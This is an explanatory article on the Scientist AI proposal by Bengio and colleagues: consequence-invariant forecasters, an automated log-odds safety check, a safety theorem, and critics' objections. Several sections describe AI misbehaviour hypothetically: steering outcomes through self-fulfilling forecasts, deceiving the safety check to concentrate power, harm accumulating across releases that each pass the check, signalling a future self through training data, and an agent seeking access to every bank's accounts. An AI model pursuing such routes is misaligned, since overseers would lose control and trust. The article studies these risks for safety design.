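A language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people tend to say, including when they are lying or bargaining. Scientist AI's developers would rewrite most text as statements about who said what. "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chairman said on Monday that the bank was sound", which is true even if the bank is about to fail. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the training data as plain facts.

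The forecaster then has to estimate whether the chairman was right. Suppose that 90% of similar banks are sound, that the chairman of a sound bank would call it sound 99% of the time, and that the chairman of a failing bank would do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the bank is sound, given what the chairman said, is

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.904

The statement hardly changes the estimate, because almost any chairman would have made it. A model trained to imitate people would instead learn to make the statement.

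Training aims to bring all of the forecaster's answers close to the result of this kind of reasoning, known as the Bayesian posterior:

P_n = P₀( · | D_n)

P₀ gives the probabilities of accounts of how the world works before the forecaster has seen any data, and is higher for accounts with shorter descriptions. D_n is the set of n records, and P_n gives the probabilities after the forecaster has updated on them. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, so a second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might be relevant to a question, such as "the bank holds many bad loans". The forecaster estimates how likely each statement is and averages over the possibilities.

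This target also weakens the incentive to gather more data. D_n is fixed, so new records would not bring the forecaster any closer to the target. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The forecaster would average over them and have no incentive to run an experiment that could decide between them. More computing power would still help it approximate P_n.

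The Scientist AI case depends on the forecaster treating "X is true" as a statement about the world. The forecaster might instead learn to read it as "informed people would say X", which would bring back imitation. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the first meaning because a single fact can explain both measurements and many people's claims. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the forecaster gives consistent answers to translated or rephrased versions of a claim. Their design also requires developers to train the forecaster from scratch rather than start from an existing language model.

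### Leaving the choice of forecast to outside code

When a forecast could affect the outcome, the code queries the forecaster for the probability of that outcome if people saw a particular forecast. In the bank example, the code would find the three self-fulfilling forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, then select one itself. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is still an open problem.

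The code also runs a safety check before releasing a forecast. It uses the forecaster to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if people see the forecast, and again if they don't. It then converts both probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more.

Suppose developers have specified a bank run as a harm, and the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing.

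| Forecast | Chance of a run after release | Rise in log-odds compared with printing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None, because the risk falls |
| 60% | 60% | 1.79 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.58 |

With a threshold of 1, only the 10% forecast would pass. The same check can block dangerous information. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The forecaster estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. Because of the risk of harm, the code returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

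The code does choose outputs for their effects, so the system as a whole can steer events. The code's advantage over a forecaster that steers is that people can read and change its rules. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. Forecasting for a newspaper could be one such case, since readers who knew about the safety check might take a missing forecast as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

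### Training that ignores consequences

The forecaster would still be dangerous if training gave it goals of its own. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this by never rewarding, penalising or selecting a forecaster because of what its forecasts bring about. Developers can't use reinforcement learning on live outcomes or choose among saved versions by checking how accurate their published forecasts were. The second restriction blocks the kind of selection that led some of the learners studied by Krueger and colleagues to influence their own future data.

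The forecaster can still learn about consequences. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the World Cup. The player could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Training on a fixed set of records never rewards the forecaster for doing this, but the forecaster can learn that people sometimes do.

If published forecasts affect the world, developers can record the results as ordinary events and include them in the data for a later training run. But they would also have to keep those effects from influencing which forecaster they select between runs. If they kept the training methods whose forecasters had done best on live questions, they could end up selecting a forecaster partly because its forecasts had changed the outcomes.

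Bengio and colleagues also define invariance formally. Imagine relabelling future events in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. If σ is the relabelling, a forecaster is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y when x is true. The forecaster must treat heads exactly as it would treat tails if the labels were swapped. The Bayesian posterior meets this condition, but so does a forecaster that answers 50% to everything, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Real forecasters will break the condition by making uneven mistakes. The paper therefore applies it to training, which must treat a forecaster and its relabelled counterpart in the same way.

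### The random walk

The paper illustrates the definition with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The forecaster gives the chance that the next step will be to the right. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling because it becomes the true chance.

A forecaster with perfect report honesty could use this to move the marker to +10. It would forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was below +10, and a 25% chance whenever it was above. The marker would eventually spend about 78% of its time within one step of +10, and every forecast would be accurate.

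A consequence-invariant forecaster can't do this. Swapping left and right leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, so the forecaster must treat the two sides as mirror images:

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. To reach +10, the forecaster would have to say 75% at +5 and also at −5. But if it says 75% at +5, the condition requires it to say 25% at −5. At zero, it must say 50%.

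Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition doesn't stop a forecaster from pushing the marker towards zero, because saying 25% at +5 and 75% at −5 treats both sides alike. It could also push the marker away from zero on both sides, for the same reason. The definition rules out favouring one of two mirror-image outcomes, but it allows favouring an outcome that has no mirror image.

This gap matters because a forecaster can make events more predictable without favouring either side. In the random walk, an honest 50% forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.5, while an honest 25% or 75% forecast has 0.625. A forecaster that acted to raise its score could therefore push the marker towards zero and still satisfy the formal condition. The informal rule against rewarding consequences keeps training from encouraging this, because training never uses scores on live forecasts. The paper leaves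 the exact relationship between the rule and the formal definition to future work.

Bank runs have the same problem. A panic and a calm week aren't symmetric, since depositors' past behaviour makes one more likely than the other. The formal condition may therefore do little to stop a forecaster from favouring one of them, and most of the protection has to come from how developers train the forecaster.

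### The safety theorem

Training could accidentally produce a dangerous forecaster even if it never rewards the forecaster for its influence. The safety theorem limits the chance of this. Bengio and colleagues call a forecaster dangerous if using it with the safety check in place would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with releasing no forecasts.

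Training starts from a network with random parameters and tries to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior. The paper groups all possible forecasters into narrow bands with similar losses. At every stage of training,

P(the forecaster is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous forecasters in any band before training. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share in any band. For example, if at most one forecaster in a trillion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the limit on that chance would be 1, and the theorem would offer no reassurance.

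The proof is simple algebra. The overall chance of a dangerous forecaster is the average share of dangerous forecasters across the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each band. If no band's share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, the average can't either. The difficult part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

R_shell might be small because causing serious harm would require many errors that fit together. The paper imagines a forecaster that acts as the safety check for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the forecasters in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

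0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

But all of a neural network's answers depend on the same parameters, so its errors may not be independent. If 1% of forecasters wrongly believed that flattery never harms anyone, and this belief caused all 10,000 errors, the share of forecasters making all of them would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

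An appendix contains a similar geometric argument. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions, ten of which are safety checks, and its errors are equally likely to point in any direction. The safety checks would account for 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they accounted for 10% or more would be less than one in 10^17. However, according to the appendix, dangerous forecasters could be much more common if harmful errors tended to lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

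The case for a small C_bad is that training never selects forecasters by the harm they would cause. However, training could still favour dangerous forecasters because planning is a general way to solve problems. A network might learn to plan because this helps it predict what people will do, and it might develop goals in the process. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal its goals in its explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which would raise its loss. This is a reason to expect a small C_bad, but they have no measurements to support it.

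They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous forecasters within a band. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The search would also be hard because random networks almost never forecast well, so sampling them would reveal little about low-loss bands.

A simpler result does not assume that C_bad is small. With unlimited training, the forecaster would match the Bayesian posterior, which is safe if the safety check works well enough over a long series of releases. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect forecasters that developers would get with limited training.

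### Whether gaining power would require deception

One harm Bengio and colleagues consider is a system concentrating money, computing power or political influence in a single actor, possibly itself, against the aims of its safety check. They argue that doing this reliably "requires sustained deception". They also argue that a system that gathered resources without systematically deceiving its evaluators would still have to underestimate harm, and across an even wider range of questions about resources.

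The argument works because of the safety check. Before releasing each forecast, the code queries the forecaster on whether the release would help to concentrate power. If the forecaster honestly answers yes, the code withholds the forecast, so a forecaster could keep gaining power only by giving the check false answers. This is like asking a truthful AI whether it plans to take power, except that the code runs the query automatically.

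Honesty gives no such protection against anything the code doesn't check for. In the earlier example, the forecaster chooses between accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%, and a panic would lead regulators to give it live access to every bank's accounts. The check can block the 90% forecast if developers have specified bank runs or this kind of access as harms. If they have specified only toxins and cyberattacks, both forecasts pass, and the code's other rules determine the choice.

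Bengio and colleagues allow several kinds of rule for choosing a forecast. The code may choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of the specified harm. It may also compare forecasts by how closely they match the resulting probability, but that can't separate 10% from 90%, because both match exactly. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without considering the consequences, for example by taking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If this means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would print 60%, and a run would be six times as likely as if it printed 10%.

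In this design, the forecaster doesn't seek power by getting the 90% forecast published, because whoever writes the code, not the forecaster, chooses between calm and panic.

Harms that nobody specified are a wider problem. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand an AI trying to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect definition is acceptable here because developers use it only in the safety check and to analyse the system, so training gives the forecaster no reason to look for gaps. This is a strong answer to the worry that the forecaster would deliberately exploit the definition, but honest forecasts could still cause an unspecified harm by accident, and people could still exploit the gaps themselves.

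Harm can also build up through releases that each pass the check. Suppose the code withholds any forecast that would raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 or more, but releases 100 forecasts that each raise them by 0.09. If the effects add up, the probability of the harm rises from 1% to almost 99%. The harm could be a gradual concentration of power, and it could happen even if every answer to the safety check were honest. The paper therefore says that developers must separately check or assume that the whole series of releases is safe, perhaps by setting a total risk budget.

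### Hidden knowledge and other limits

A forecaster might know things its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI's explanations are meant to help, because the forecaster has to assign probabilities to the statements that support its answer. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that the problem is only partly solved.

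In the 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust its confident answers. But withheld knowledge could weaken the safety check. If the forecaster puts the chance of a harm at 50% whether or not the code releases a forecast, the log-odds don't change and the forecast passes. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding forecasts when uncertainty is large, but the basic rule in their paper compares only the two probabilities.

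The theorem also measures danger by what the Bayesian posterior predicts, not by what would actually happen. If the data contains too little information about a hazard, a forecaster could count as safe and still cause harm. The paper doesn't cover honest mistakes of this kind, or training data selected to cause harm. It also leaves open whether several of these forecasters would remain safe when they interact.

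The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse either. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said it covers only an AI doing harm "of its own accord". He thought a small group using AI to build a dictatorship was probably more likely than a loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to avoid losing control.

The paper's introduction first said that the forecaster "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, while the version of 14 July says that it "is given no stake". This change reflects how much the argument can establish. Developers can control what training rewards, but the theorem is meant to estimate whether a forecaster develops preferences anyway.

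### Objections to the earlier proposal

Bengio and colleagues first proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and the 2026 paper answers some of the objections to that version. One was that a forecaster which ignored its own effects would make poor predictions, because people would act on what it told them. Another was that there may be no single correct probability when the forecast changes the outcome. The 2026 design addresses both by having the forecaster predict what would follow from each possible forecast. Each of these predictions has its own correct probability, even if several forecasts would be self-fulfilling.

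Critics also worried that the forecaster could send messages to its future self by influencing events that would later appear in its training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that it keeps no memory between questions and that the current training run doesn't reward attempts to influence later data. This removes the incentive, but a later dataset may still contain the effects of earlier forecasts. However, using new data in later runs answers the related objection that a forecaster with no feedback would become less accurate as the world changed.

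One objection is that natural language may be too ambiguous for precise questions. The paper answers that an honest forecaster should express this ambiguity as uncertainty, which should make the safety check more cautious if one possible meaning is dangerous. Another objection is that it is very hard to check whether an AI has preferences. The paper concedes that developers can't easily test for consequence-invariance by observing behaviour.

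Another objection is that a more capable AI might be able to mislead the forecaster about the purpose of its actions, which would be a serious weakness in a system meant to supervise other AIs. Companies and governments that want AI agents may also have little interest in a system that only makes predictions, and a safe forecaster wouldn't stop someone else from releasing an unsafe agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the proposal, if it succeeded, would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that it is hard to see how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly avoids the self-modelling problem by letting the forecaster model the effects of its own published answers.

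### Progress towards a working system

The later paper *AI Safety* (September 2026) describes Scientist AI as an important way to make a forecaster safer, but argues that developers should combine it with independent verification and controls on the wider system. For example, if an AI agent proposed a software patch, the forecaster could estimate the risks, but other parts of the system would still have to verify the proposal and control what the agent could do.

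The design is far from complete. The July paper lists what rewriting the training data must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would initially monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions.

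LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 to help train and test the main components at scale, and that Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to this work in September. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio, a full-scale model that could match the leading AI systems would cost billions.

### Turning the forecaster into an agent

Many customers want AI systems that act, and Bengio told Wiblin that an honest forecaster could provide the basis for one. The system would estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and could use these estimates to choose what to do. Bengio said the mathematics behind the forecaster could be extended to give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantees.

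The forecaster's honesty would not stop this agent from seeking power. Suppose a user wants accurate warnings of bank runs. The forecaster estimates that the agent has a 70% chance of meeting this goal with public data and an 85% chance with live access to every bank's accounts. If the agent picks the action most likely to succeed, it will try to get that access unless the safety goal excludes it. The system as a whole would then be seeking power because power would help with its task, even though the forecaster has no goals and nobody has been deceived.

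A small amount of code can turn predictions into goal-directed behaviour. For example, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when somebody adds a line of code to play the highest-rated move. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its forecaster isn't one. They argue that this is safer than an agent with hidden goals, because the system's goals are in code that people can inspect. But people would still have to notice that an ordinary goal, such as giving accurate warnings, could give the agent a reason to gain access to every account.

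The July paper doesn't extend its safety guarantee to these agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes them as a subject of current research. The paper does allow limited use of tools, such as searching a database, if this helps the forecaster answer the present question more accurately. If part of the system learns which tools to use, its success must be measured by that accuracy and not by effects on the world. If developers trained the forecaster itself on the results of its actions, the theorem would no longer apply.
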